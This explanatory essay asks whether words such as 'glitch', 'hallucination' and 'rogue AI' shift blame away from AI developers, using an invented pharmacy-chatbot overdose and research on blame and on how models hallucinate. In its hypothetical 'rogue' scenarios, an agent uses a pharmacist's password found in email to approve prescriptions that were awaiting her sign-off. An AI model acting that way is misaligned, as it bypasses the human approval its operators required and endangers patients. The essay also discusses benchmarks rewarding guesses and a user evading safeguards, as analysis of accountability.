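# Do words like "glitch," "hallucination" and "rogue AI" shift blame away from developers?

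## The labels and the kinds of responsibility at stake

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, journalists and company spokespeople may call the failure a "glitch", "bug" or "malfunction". They may write that a chatbot "hallucinated" when it stated a falsehood as fact, or call a system a "rogue AI" when it did something nobody asked of it. Critics object that such words draw attention away from the firms that built, tested and released the system. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes this case against human-like wording in general. It argues that responsibility looks harder to assign when a system "decided" something than when a firm "configured, tested, and deployed a model with known limitations". Close reading can test the critics' claims about what the words mean, but not their claims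 about how the words affect what readers, jurors and regulators think and do.

An invented case illustrates the differences. A pharmacy chain called Marlow runs a website chatbot built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Another firm, Tessaly, trained the model and licenses it to Marlow. Before release, Tessaly's testers found that the model got about 2% of dosing questions wrong, and Tessaly told Marlow. Marlow opened the chatbot to customers anyway, with no pharmacist checking the answers. A customer asks how much of a painkiller she can take in a day, and the chatbot gives a figure twice the safe limit. She takes that amount and is hospitalized with liver damage.

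Here are four ways to report it.

| Description | Cause | Actor | Could anyone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A glitch in a pharmacy's chatbot led to an overdose." | A technical fault | None | No hint either way |
| "A pharmacy's chatbot hallucinated a dose, and a customer overdosed." | A lapse in something like a mind | The chatbot, though not on purpose | Apparently not |
| "A rogue AI told a pharmacy customer to take twice the safe dose." | The system's own conduct | The AI | Perhaps, by whoever should have controlled it |
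| "Marlow gave customers a Tessaly chatbot that both firms knew got two dosing answers in a hundred wrong, and one customer overdosed." | A release with a known error rate | Marlow and Tessaly | Yes: delay it, restrict it or check its answers |

The glitch sentence is not false, since nobody at either firm wanted the customer to take that dose. The rogue sentence is the hardest to defend on these facts, because the chatbot was answering customers' questions, as Marlow had set it up to do. The sentence that names the firms is not neutral either, because it leaves out how often Marlow's own staff get a dose wrong over the telephone. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell whether a two per cent error rate was reckless or an improvement.

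That last sentence also gives the error rate, which the others leave out. A reader who blames Marlow more after reading it may be responding to the new information rather than the wording. Framing an event means describing it so that some features stand out and others go unnoticed, without necessarily stating anything untrue. To isolate the effect of framing, a test must hold the facts fixed and change only the words.

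### Removing the actor, or supplying another

These words work in two ways, though critics tend to group them together. A glitch label removes every actor from the account, so that the overdose becomes something that just happened, while a rogue label makes the machine an actor. Grammar can do this too, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI. A verb such as "say" invites readers to treat its subject as an intentional speaker, so "the chatbot told her to take eight grams" implies a speaker even without the word "rogue". The two kinds of label should therefore affect blame differently. If glitch labels work as critics fear, they should lower blame on everyone involved and on the machine. Rogue labels should raise blame on the machine, but they may or may not lower it on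 the firm.

"Hallucination" does some of both. In its ordinary sense a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. According to Freire and colleagues, the word can leave users with the idea that the system knows the truth and has lost its grip on it for a moment. That supplies a mind. But people do not choose to hallucinate, so the word also suggests an involuntary fault. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports a related complaint, that the term makes plain errors sound like an amusing quirk. Brookings adds that it lumps together very different problems, among them missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. For Marlow the difference is practical. If the model had no dosing table to consult, Marlow could have given it one, and nobody would guess as much from the word "hallucinated". (Why models state falsehoods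 is a technical question, and some of the answers lead back to choices made in training.)

Researchers have proposed replacements, including "confabulation", "bullshit" and "AI mirage". These may better describe what a model does, but none of them mentions a firm, and "mirage" implies that the error lies in the user's perception.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least three things. Causal responsibility is having caused the harm. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters here, is deserving blame for it. Legal responsibility is being answerable for it in law, usually by paying.

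Someone can cause an outcome without being a fit target for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the examples of a young child and of a person who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch she had no reason to think dangerous. Ordinary people also distinguish causing harm from being to blame for it when they judge machines. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user who ordered an AI system to hack bank accounts, which it did. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 62 for causing the losses and 47 for blame, and gave the user 82 and 87.

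According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts set three conditions for moral responsibility: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and weigh the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Marlow and Tessaly appear to meet all three. Real cases are often less clear. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The entry introduces it as a "malfunctioning" machine, then lists not only software errors but also inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. So an author can use a glitch word and still describe the human failures in full. The investigators cited in the entry also found it hard to blame any single person, because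 no one contribution would necessarily have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is a reason for some caution about the critics' charge, since an account may name no culprit partly because of how the event happened, and not only because of the words used to describe it.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear responsibility, much as it treats a dog that bites. A court can therefore order only a person or a company to compensate Marlow's customer.

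Either of two companies could be blamed. A developer, here Tessaly, trains a model and decides how it is tested and released. A deployer, here Marlow, is the firm or person that uses the model in a product or service. One firm can be both, and statutes define these roles differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, uses "provider" for anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Marlow might therefore count as a provider if the chatbot carries its brand. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* uses "developer" and "deployer", but it excludes many chatbots that only give consumers information, so Marlow's would probably fall outside it.

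Both firms made design choices. These are decisions that could have gone another way, such as those about a training objective, a safeguard, a permission or a release date. Tessaly chose to license the model with its existing error rate. Marlow chose to let it answer dosing questions and not to pay a pharmacist to read the answers. The critics complain that "glitch", "hallucination" and "rogue AI" hide choices like these.

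### How people arrive at blame

To see how a word could have that effect, it helps to have an account of how anyone comes to blame anyone. A standard one in psychology is the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*. They propose that people ask a series of questions, and that the answer to one decides whether and how they go on to the next:

1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
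2. Did an agent, meaning a person or a group, cause it? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but blame does not arise, because it has no target.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons reduce blame and bad ones increase it.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented the event (obligation), and could the agent have done so (capacity)? Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and having the means to stop it.

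People follow this order by default but skip ahead when they already know some of the answers. To be blamed, an agent must also be morally eligible, meaning that it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. People blame infants little or not at all because infants lack these abilities.

A glitch label could affect the second question, whether an agent was involved. Malle and colleagues observe that an outcome, such as a scratch on a car door, reveals very little, not even whether anyone was involved, whereas a behaviour is tied to an agent. Calling the wrong dose a "glitch" presents it as a mere outcome. Many readers will look for an agent anyway and can easily think of a pharmacy. The word could then affect how they judge capacity, because a glitch sounds like something nobody sees coming. A 1997 experiment that Malle and colleagues cite gives some reason to think this would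 matter. Participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts, so a word that keeps precautions out of mind might reduce blame.

The word "glitch" doesn't help Marlow much on the third question, because everyone already agrees that the harm was unintentional. Blame for unintentional harm depends on obligation and capacity. On those points, the known error rate does the most damage to Marlow's position, and a pharmacy, whose job includes getting doses right, has the least room to deny a duty.

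A rogue label also affects the second question, by naming the machine as the agent. It then pushes the reader toward "intentionally" at the third and hints at a motive at the fourth. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, uses the path model to identify two ways of reducing blame, which are denying the causal link and denying that the accused is morally eligible for blame. "The AI went rogue" comes close to doing both, since it implies that the firm did not cause the harm and that the machine that did is not a proper target for blame. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the legal worry that designers and operators might point to an agent's autonomy to absolve themselves. But the word could also increase the blame on them. Readers may look for whoever is responsible for the machine, as they would for a rogue employee's employer or a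 loose dog's owner, and may hold that keeper to a stricter duty if they think the machine is dangerous. The word's meaning does not determine whether it reduces or increases blame.

The word "hallucination" presents the chatbot as the one that acted, describes the act as unintentional, and suggests that such errors come with the technology.

A label could also matter after someone has privately judged who is to blame, because people who blame someone aloud have to give grounds. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, describes how communities set standards of evidence for blame and expect people to meet them. A customer who has heard only that there was a glitch may suspect Marlow but have no evidence to offer.

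*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the path model holds for harms that involve AI. In the study, 199 American participants acted as mock jurors in four invented cases, including one about a weight-loss plan and one about deleted business data. They answered yes-or-no questions about cause, obligation and capacity for each party, then divided the fault in percentages. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of the model's conditions against it received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with about 58 per cent under random shuffling. However, parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs. The path model therefore predicts who gets more blame fairly well, but it predicts the amount poorly. A label that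 changes one of the answers could reorder the parties, but the model can't predict how much their shares would shift.

The same experiment shows how people may reassign blame they first gave to a machine. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One participant, who had first given 15 per cent to the AI, raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 per cent and the user's from 35 to 45, but lowered the deployer's from 40 to 30. If the deployer ought to take over the AI's whole share, 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI wrongly moved some of that share to the victim or the user. If the AI's share ought to be spread in proportion to everyone else's, the count falls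 to 26 of 95. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the labels, so the experiment does not show that "rogue AI" puts blame on machines, but it does suggest that such blame, wherever it comes from, can end up counting against the person who was hurt.

### Three questions for the evidence

The most modest claim, and the easiest to test, is that the label changes what readers believe happened. Researchers could give two groups the same facts about the overdose, using "glitch" for one group and a plainer word for the other, and ask both whether anyone at Marlow could have prevented it.

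The answer doesn't settle whether the label lowers the blame on the firm, because a reader can accept that the overdose was an accident and still blame Marlow for it in full. The way a survey measures blame also greatly affects what its results show. Nguyen and colleagues used a shared-total measure, in which the percentages must add up to 100, so any blame given to the AI leaves less for the other parties combined. Carro and Lagnado used independent ratings, with a separate scale for each party. The AI and the firm can both score 90 on these scales, so more blame for the AI doesn't necessarily mean less for anyone else.

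The label may have less effect on courts and regulators, because judges and jurors hear evidence at length and the law sorts failures into its own categories, including several kinds of product defect. The everyday word may not even help the firm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to, among other things, serious harm to a person's health, so Marlow would gain nothing under that definition by calling the wrong dose a malfunction. There is also some evidence that people judge liability differently from blame. In the bail study, the patterns that linked causality and blame across different phrasings did not carry over directly to judgments of liability. But even if the label doesn't sway judges, it could keep a case from reaching court, if the customer reads "glitch" in Marlow's apology, blames the overdose on bad luck and never calls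 a lawyer.

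## Arguments that the labels excuse developers, and the replies

Critics of these labels seldom set their argument out step by step. Applied to the Marlow overdose, it seems to need four claims:

1. A news story that says "glitch" or "rogue AI" leaves Marlow and Tessaly out, or puts the chatbot in their place.
2. Readers blame the actor they are shown, and blame nobody if the story has no actor.
3. Whatever blame they give to the chatbot, or to bad luck, comes off the two firms.
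4. The firms therefore answer for less, whether in apologies, compensation or new rules.

Readers can check the first claim by reading the story, but the other three are empirical. Most of the writing that makes the argument is philosophical and offers little empirical evidence, though it does explain how the effect could occur. Some of it is more careful than the slogan that "glitch" excuses companies.

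### Bugs, many hands and the blamed computer

The argument is older than chatbots. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of computer ethics, made it in a 1994 article, "Computing and Accountability", which Weckert (2007) reprinted in *Computer Ethics*, an anthology. She begins with a teacher who demands to know which pupil hit her with a spitball. A boy in the back row raises his hand. He may have been aiming at somebody else, but he has stepped forward to answer for what happened, and that is what Nissenbaum means by accountability. She thought computerized societies were losing it, and she identified four barriers:

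- **Many hands.** The difficulty of singling anyone out, as in the Therac-25 case, grows when teams build software out of pieces that other teams wrote.
- **Bugs.** Programmers regard errors as a natural hazard of any large system, which makes it seem unreasonable to hold anyone to account for a particular one.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** A bank clerk says the computer made the mistake, and the customer, who now has an explanation, may not ask about the people behind it.
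- **Ownership without liability.** Software firms claim strong property rights in their programs, while their licences disclaim responsibility for the damage. Nissenbaum quotes an Apple licence under which the buyer assumes "the entire risk" as to quality and performance.

Words are at most part of the problem Nissenbaum described. Even if every newspaper stopped using the word "glitch", many hands and licence terms would still be obstacles for Marlow's customer. She doesn't know which firm decided to do without a pharmacist, and the contract that might show this is not public.

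Nissenbaum also thought that some bugs are nobody's fault. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because of a defective design, but analysts tend to blame nobody because the builders had followed the best specifications of the day. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite known limitations in its O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, and critics call that reckless. Nissenbaum's worry is that people who accept bugs as inevitable will treat every software failure as blameless and overlook the reckless ones. This charge is narrower than the popular one and easier to defend. A reader who learns only that Marlow's chatbot had a glitch can't tell which kind of failure it was.

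Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning has made the excuse more plausible. A model that learns from data will get some cases wrong, and engineers usually distrust one that scores 100 per cent because it has probably fitted its training examples too closely. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour-detection system that is 94 per cent accurate, both in testing and in use. When it misses a tumour, the developer can call the miss a bug. If nobody accepts that, the developer can say the model is performing as promised, since six errors in a hundred were expected. Cooper and colleagues reply that human decisions produce the margin of error, which is not a fixed property of the system.

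Tessaly's 2 per cent is the same sort of number. Nobody could have predicted which customer would get the wrong dose, but both firms knew that some would, and Marlow decided the rate was good enough for questions about painkillers. "Glitch" is a poor word for an error rate that a firm has measured and accepted, however readers interpret it. What counts as unavoidable also changes. If other pharmacies got their chatbots down to one wrong dose in ten thousand, Marlow's two in a hundred would start to look like negligence.

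### "Hallucination" and its rivals

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article by three philosophers, makes the best-known case against the word "hallucination". When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his eyesight, which is nearly always reliable, has failed. The philosophers argue that a chatbot's false statement is not a failure of this kind, because the program was not designed to represent the world and nothing in the process of predicting the next word checks whether the result is true. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, which would cover a chatbot's correct answers as well as its false ones.

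They think word choice matters because a bad metaphor misleads people about the technology and encourages them to see a mind in it, and because attributing agency to programs "may shift blame" from the users and programmers. They give no data on the shift in blame, so "may" is appropriate.

The word "bullshit" has one advantage for the critics. Saying that Marlow's chatbot hallucinated suggests that something went wrong that afternoon, whereas calling it a bullshit machine raises the question of why a pharmacy installed one. But we blame people for bullshitting and not for hallucinating, so if readers do blame the actor they are shown, the new word could put more blame on the chatbot than the old one did. Philosophers making an academic version of the argument partly guard against this by distinguishing "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which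 requires an intention to mislead people about what one is up to. They are confident only that chatbots produce the soft kind, but a newspaper reader is unlikely to know the difference. Their account of the technology also fits a language model on its own better than a product that looks things up before it answers.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, also criticise a practice they call "glosslighting." A speaker uses a familiar word that has a narrow technical definition, so that the public hears the familiar meaning and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if anybody objects. This is the AI version of strategic polysemy, in which a word has several related meanings and a speaker benefits from using two of them at once. Tessaly might advertise an "agent" that "reasons" about a customer's medicines, then explain after the overdose that an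 agent is just a program that calls a model repeatedly. LaCroix and colleagues hold people responsible for misreadings they could easily have foreseen, even if they didn't intend to deceive, and don't accept scare quotes or a footnote as a defence.

If they are right, the words benefit a firm both after something goes wrong and beforehand, by making its product sound more capable. But sounding more capable may also hurt the firm, because a customer who bought a system that "reasons" has stronger grounds for complaint when it doesn't reason than a customer who bought a text predictor. The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure blame, so it can't show which effect is larger.

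It also gives a short history of "hallucination", which doesn't fit the idea that companies invented the word as an excuse. A 1982 report on programs that summarize English text used it for complete misreadings that the program produced with no sign of error, though popular accounts trace the word to a 2015 blog post by one of OpenAI's founding members. The report's writer thought producing no analysis would probably be better. The word was closer to praise in image processing, where work on fingerprints in 1985 and on faces in 1999 used it for pictures that were literally false but useful.

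The 1982 writer used "hallucination" to criticize a system, in nearly the sense it has now. If the word sounds forgiving today, that is probably because of who uses it and how often. The complaint is now so widely accepted that it no longer sounds much like criticism. LaCroix and colleagues observe that "language models hallucinate" now passes without explanation, while anyone who denies it has to explain at length what they mean.

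### Where the blame goes

Nissenbaum argues that people are tempted to blame computers because computers do jobs that people in positions of responsibility used to do, such as approving loans and choosing antibiotics. We held the loan adviser and the doctor to account, so when a program takes over their work, it is tempting to blame the program instead. Bullets never had such a role, and no one excuses a murderer by blaming the bullet.

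An early interview study suggests that people can see agency in a computer without blaming it for errors. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students, of whom 83 per cent attributed decision-making, intentions or both to computers, but only 21 per cent consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small, the students knew more about computers than most people do, and the study predates modern chatbots. Still, the gap is a problem for any argument that assumes readers will blame an AI because a story presents it as an actor.

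Even if some readers do blame the chatbot, that doesn't show that Marlow benefits. Blame might be a fixed sum, so that whatever falls on the chatbot doesn't fall on Marlow. Or readers might stop looking once they have found an explanation, which is closer to what Nissenbaum says about the bank clerk. If the problem is that readers stop too early, a story that says "rogue AI" in the headline and names Marlow in the next line may not help the firm, whereas if blame is a fixed sum, naming Marlow would only partly correct the shift in blame.

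Responsibility need not be a fixed amount divided among people. Nissenbaum holds that when several people are collectively responsible for a harm, each can be fully accountable, because "many hands ought not make the burden of accountability light". Compensation is different, because once one party has paid the victim in full, the others owe the victim nothing. In the same anthology, Donald Gotterbarn distinguishes negative responsibility, in which people look for a single culprit and clear everyone else once they find one, from positive responsibility, in which several people can be responsible to varying degrees. Which of these is closer to how ordinary people assign blame is a question for experiments.

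Blame may also fall on a human operator instead of the machine or the firm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where the operator had little control over the automated system that failed. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar pattern as "the human user as scapegoat". Their example is Tesla, where claims that drivers had misused the Autopilot driving feature obscured responsibility for unclear or misleading guidance about how to use it.

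Blaming a person instead of the machine is not enough to assign responsibility fairly if that person had no power to change anything. Suppose Marlow had hired a pharmacist after all and given her four hundred chatbot conversations an hour to check. If she missed a wrong dose and Marlow blamed "human error," that phrase might protect both firms better than any of the labels. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors also often moved the AI's share of fault to the people closest to the harm, the user or the victim.

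### In defence of "rogue"

The simplest defence of "rogue" is that it is sometimes accurate. Suppose Tessaly replaces the chatbot with an agent that can send email and work in the pharmacy's computer systems. Marlow tells it to clear a backlog of repeat prescriptions, but to wait for a pharmacist to approve each one. The pharmacist is on holiday, so the agent finds her password in an old email, logs in as her and approves them all.

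"Malfunction" is inaccurate here because every component worked. "Marlow approved prescriptions without a pharmacist" suggests that someone at Marlow decided to do it. "Rogue" at least conveys that the system acted effectively outside its instructions. The word fits this case but not the original overdose, which is a reason to use it carefully rather than ban it.

LaCroix and colleagues would object to "agent" as well as "rogue". They describe an agentic system as a loop that generates text, calls software tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. In their view, repeated calls to a model only make the system appear to take initiative. They may be right, but the loop has still approved the prescriptions. Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" as a compromise, meaning a system that can pursue goals and act with some autonomy, but whose objectives and limits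 still come from human design and use. A reporter using this term can say that the system approved the prescriptions without implying that it should be held responsible.

There is also a safety argument for describing AI systems as if they had goals. Freire and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the most effective way to predict what it will do. An engineer who asks what the agent "wants" may see that it will look for a way around a missing approval, and so take the password out of the mailbox. A colleague who insists that the agent only predicts text may leave the password there. LaCroix and colleagues warn that talk of machine agency feeds both hype and panic, which they think serve to attract money. That may be true of some people who talk this way, but it doesn't settle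 whether thinking about the agent's goals would help Marlow protect the password.

The word "rogue" may not help a firm either. Nissenbaum points out that a circus is strictly liable if its tiger escapes and hurts someone, so it must pay even if it took every precaution. Calling the tiger dangerous does not excuse the circus. She wanted strict liability for defective consumer software too, partly because people commonly thought software more prone to error than most other technologies, while its producers denied accountability for the harm it did. By that reasoning, a firm that calls its product unpredictable gives others a reason to hold the firm to a stricter standard.

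The comparison with a circus tiger works less well when, unlike with a circus, people don't know who was responsible for the AI system. Tessaly trained the agent and Marlow gave it access to the mailbox, so each can say the other was responsible for controlling it, and a reader who has heard of neither firm may just blame the "rogue AI". The word "rogue" seems most likely to increase blame on a firm when readers learn from the same story which firm was supposed to control the system.

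### Mechanical words can leave the firm out too

Some critics want to replace human-like language with literal descriptions of the machinery. LaCroix and colleagues provide a table of substitutes for researchers who talk to journalists and policymakers, including "output divergence from training distribution" for "hallucination". A headline based on this advice, such as "Output divergence at pharmacy leads to overdose", would no longer imply that the system has a mind, but it still wouldn't name the firm. The substitute may also be no more accurate than "hallucination". Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that a made-up citation is a statistically likely sequence given the training data, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a divergence.

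Their entry for "alignment", the field's word for getting a system to do what people want, adds that one could speak more simply of "a software bug or design defect". In 1994, Nissenbaum was complaining about the word "bug". Both complaints make sense because they involve different comparisons. "Misaligned" can make a failure sound like a disagreement about values between people and a machine, while "bug" reminds readers that somebody built the system. But "bug" makes a failure sound like something nobody caused when compared with "the company shipped software that it knew was faulty".

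Developers can also use mathematics as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, a company accused of bias in its tool for assessing the risk that defendants would reoffend. Northpointe replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias. The definitions do conflict, but people still had to choose which one to satisfy. Cooper and colleagues also criticize "accountable algorithms", a slogan popular with people who want more accountability, because it implies that the algorithm is what should be held accountable.

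They also describe a case in which the excuses were not widely accepted, even in a technical community that had reason to welcome them. Many researchers traced discriminatory results to skewed training data and developed methods to correct for it, though they could have dismissed the results as a bug or as inherent in machine learning. The field came to expect developers to do the same.

### Three hard cases

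**Sometimes a part does fail.** In the Therac-25 overdoses, investigators found a faulty microswitch as well as software errors. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that kept the same software errors from hurting anyone. The designers of the Therac-25 left these out and relied on software, so "malfunction" describes the switch correctly but is a poor description of the injuries. According to Nissenbaum, the manufacturer was then slow to investigate and made no special effort to tell other clinics about the overdoses.

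In a clearer case, a memory chip in Marlow's server might fail without warning and change the number in a correct answer, even though Marlow had bought good equipment and maintained it properly. "Glitch" would then be the right word, and a headline that accused Marlow would mislead. The critics need to allow for such cases. Nissenbaum does, because she would assume that someone is accountable only until a careful investigation shows that nobody was at fault. That gives a journalist reporting on the first day a reason to write that the chatbot gave a wrong dose and that nobody yet knows why.

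**A user sets out to do harm.** A man tells the chatbot that he is a nurse, words his questions to get past its safeguards, and uses the answers to poison his wife. The headline "Rogue chatbot helps killer" hides a human choice, but mainly the killer's. A headline that named only Tessaly would hide his choice too. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed the user who ordered the hack far more than the AI that carried it out. Tessaly may still deserve some blame, since a person can be at fault for one significant cause among several, and a safeguard that gives way to anyone who claims to be a nurse is weak. Firms can also apply this defence too broadly. A company may describe a customer's misunderstanding of a confusing screen as "misuse", though the customer has not misused the product in the way a poisoner has.

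**The developer predicted it in writing.** Before selling the new agent, Tessaly discloses in a published safety report that the agent sometimes used passwords without permission during testing. Tessaly sells it anyway, and it does the same thing at Marlow. "Rogue" is still a fair description of the agent, since nobody told it to log in as the pharmacist. "Glitch" is now hard to defend because it suggests a surprise. The report also weakens any claim that Tessaly couldn't have known, which makes its case closer to that of NASA and the O-rings than to that of the bridge builders.

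But it would be odd to treat the written warning only as evidence against Tessaly. A firm that tests its product and publishes what it finds has behaved better than one that never tested, and if every published warning simply adds to the blame, firms will write fewer of them. Tessaly's responsibility also depends on what it did with the knowledge. It could have blocked the agent from reading old email. If it had instead told Marlow plainly to do so, more of the responsibility would pass to Marlow. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" shifts much less responsibility, because it gives Marlow nothing it could act on. It works more like the licence terms that left Apple's customers with the entire risk.

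## Technical evidence on the choices behind AI failures

Calling a failure a "glitch" implies that nobody's decisions caused it, which engineers can partly check. They have published detailed accounts of two kinds of failure, false statements and flattery. Both resulted from ordinary training and testing decisions, although nobody wanted these failures.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false statements to the way developers train and grade models. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In one small trial, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

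Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust it until the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text match a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if every document is true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and counts as "true" whatever the model rates as likely. Then:

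error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

The second term is tiny for a question such as a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it rates as likely and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small. When both are small, a model that missorts 10 per cent of statements should write falsehoods about 20 per cent of the time. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, which makes it easy to sort. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that wasn't in its training text.

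The same reasoning gives an estimate of the error rate on arbitrary facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The number of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

The birthday argument probably doesn't explain the overdose at Marlow, because the daily limit for a common painkiller appears many times in training text, and models seldom get such facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues list other causes that fit better, including false statements in the training text and questions unlike any in the training data. A reporter who had read only the birthday argument could get the cause of the overdose wrong.

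In the second stage, post-training, a developer tries to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. This stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", and the model often already has some indication of how likely it is to be right. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the probabilities the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions were close to its actual success rate before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and matched it less well afterward.

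### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to the way tests are scored. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0, so a developer who wants a high score should prefer that the model guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and abstaining is better.

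Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point. At *t* = 0.9 it is 9, so an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right loses a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but its grading guide might still rank that answer below a passable one that contains a falsehood.

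OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns here apply the two scoring rules to OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

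OpenAI's summary compares two models and shows that the one with nearly three times as many errors ranks higher when only right answers count. The summary also rejects the idea that hallucinations are "a mysterious glitch", which is unusual for a developer because the word could have helped deflect blame.

The account is also convenient because it puts much of the fault on benchmarks that the whole field uses, which again spreads responsibility across many people. But a university group that wrote a test in 2021 did not decide how OpenAI would train a model in 2025, and a developer can reward a model for declining to answer in its own training, whatever the public tests reward. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on such tests and show that such tests are common. They did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to compare how much they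 guessed, so it is still uncertain how much of any particular model's guessing comes from the tests.

Some scoreboards have since changed to discourage wrong guesses. In version 5.0 of a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 10 per cent of the total depends on accuracy in a knowledge test and 5 per cent on not guessing wrongly, according to a breakdown by Sebastian Raschka. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes an exception for work such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful, but a pharmacy customer cannot test a dose the way a programmer can test code.

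### How far the rates differ

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a knowledge test of the same name, which began with 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. The model has no access to the web or reference documents. It is instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it got partly right or did not answer. If a model with a rate of 59 per cent got 60 questions in a hundred fully right, it would therefore give wrong answers to about 24 of the hundred, not 59.

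In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59 per cent for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which therefore guessed more than GPT-6 Astra.

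The spread is too wide for a developer to say that a rate of 59 per cent simply comes with the technology. But nobody at OpenAI may have chosen that rate or wanted it. Models differ in their training text, size and much else. It is also easy to get a low rate by making a model useless, since one that never answered anything would score 0 per cent.

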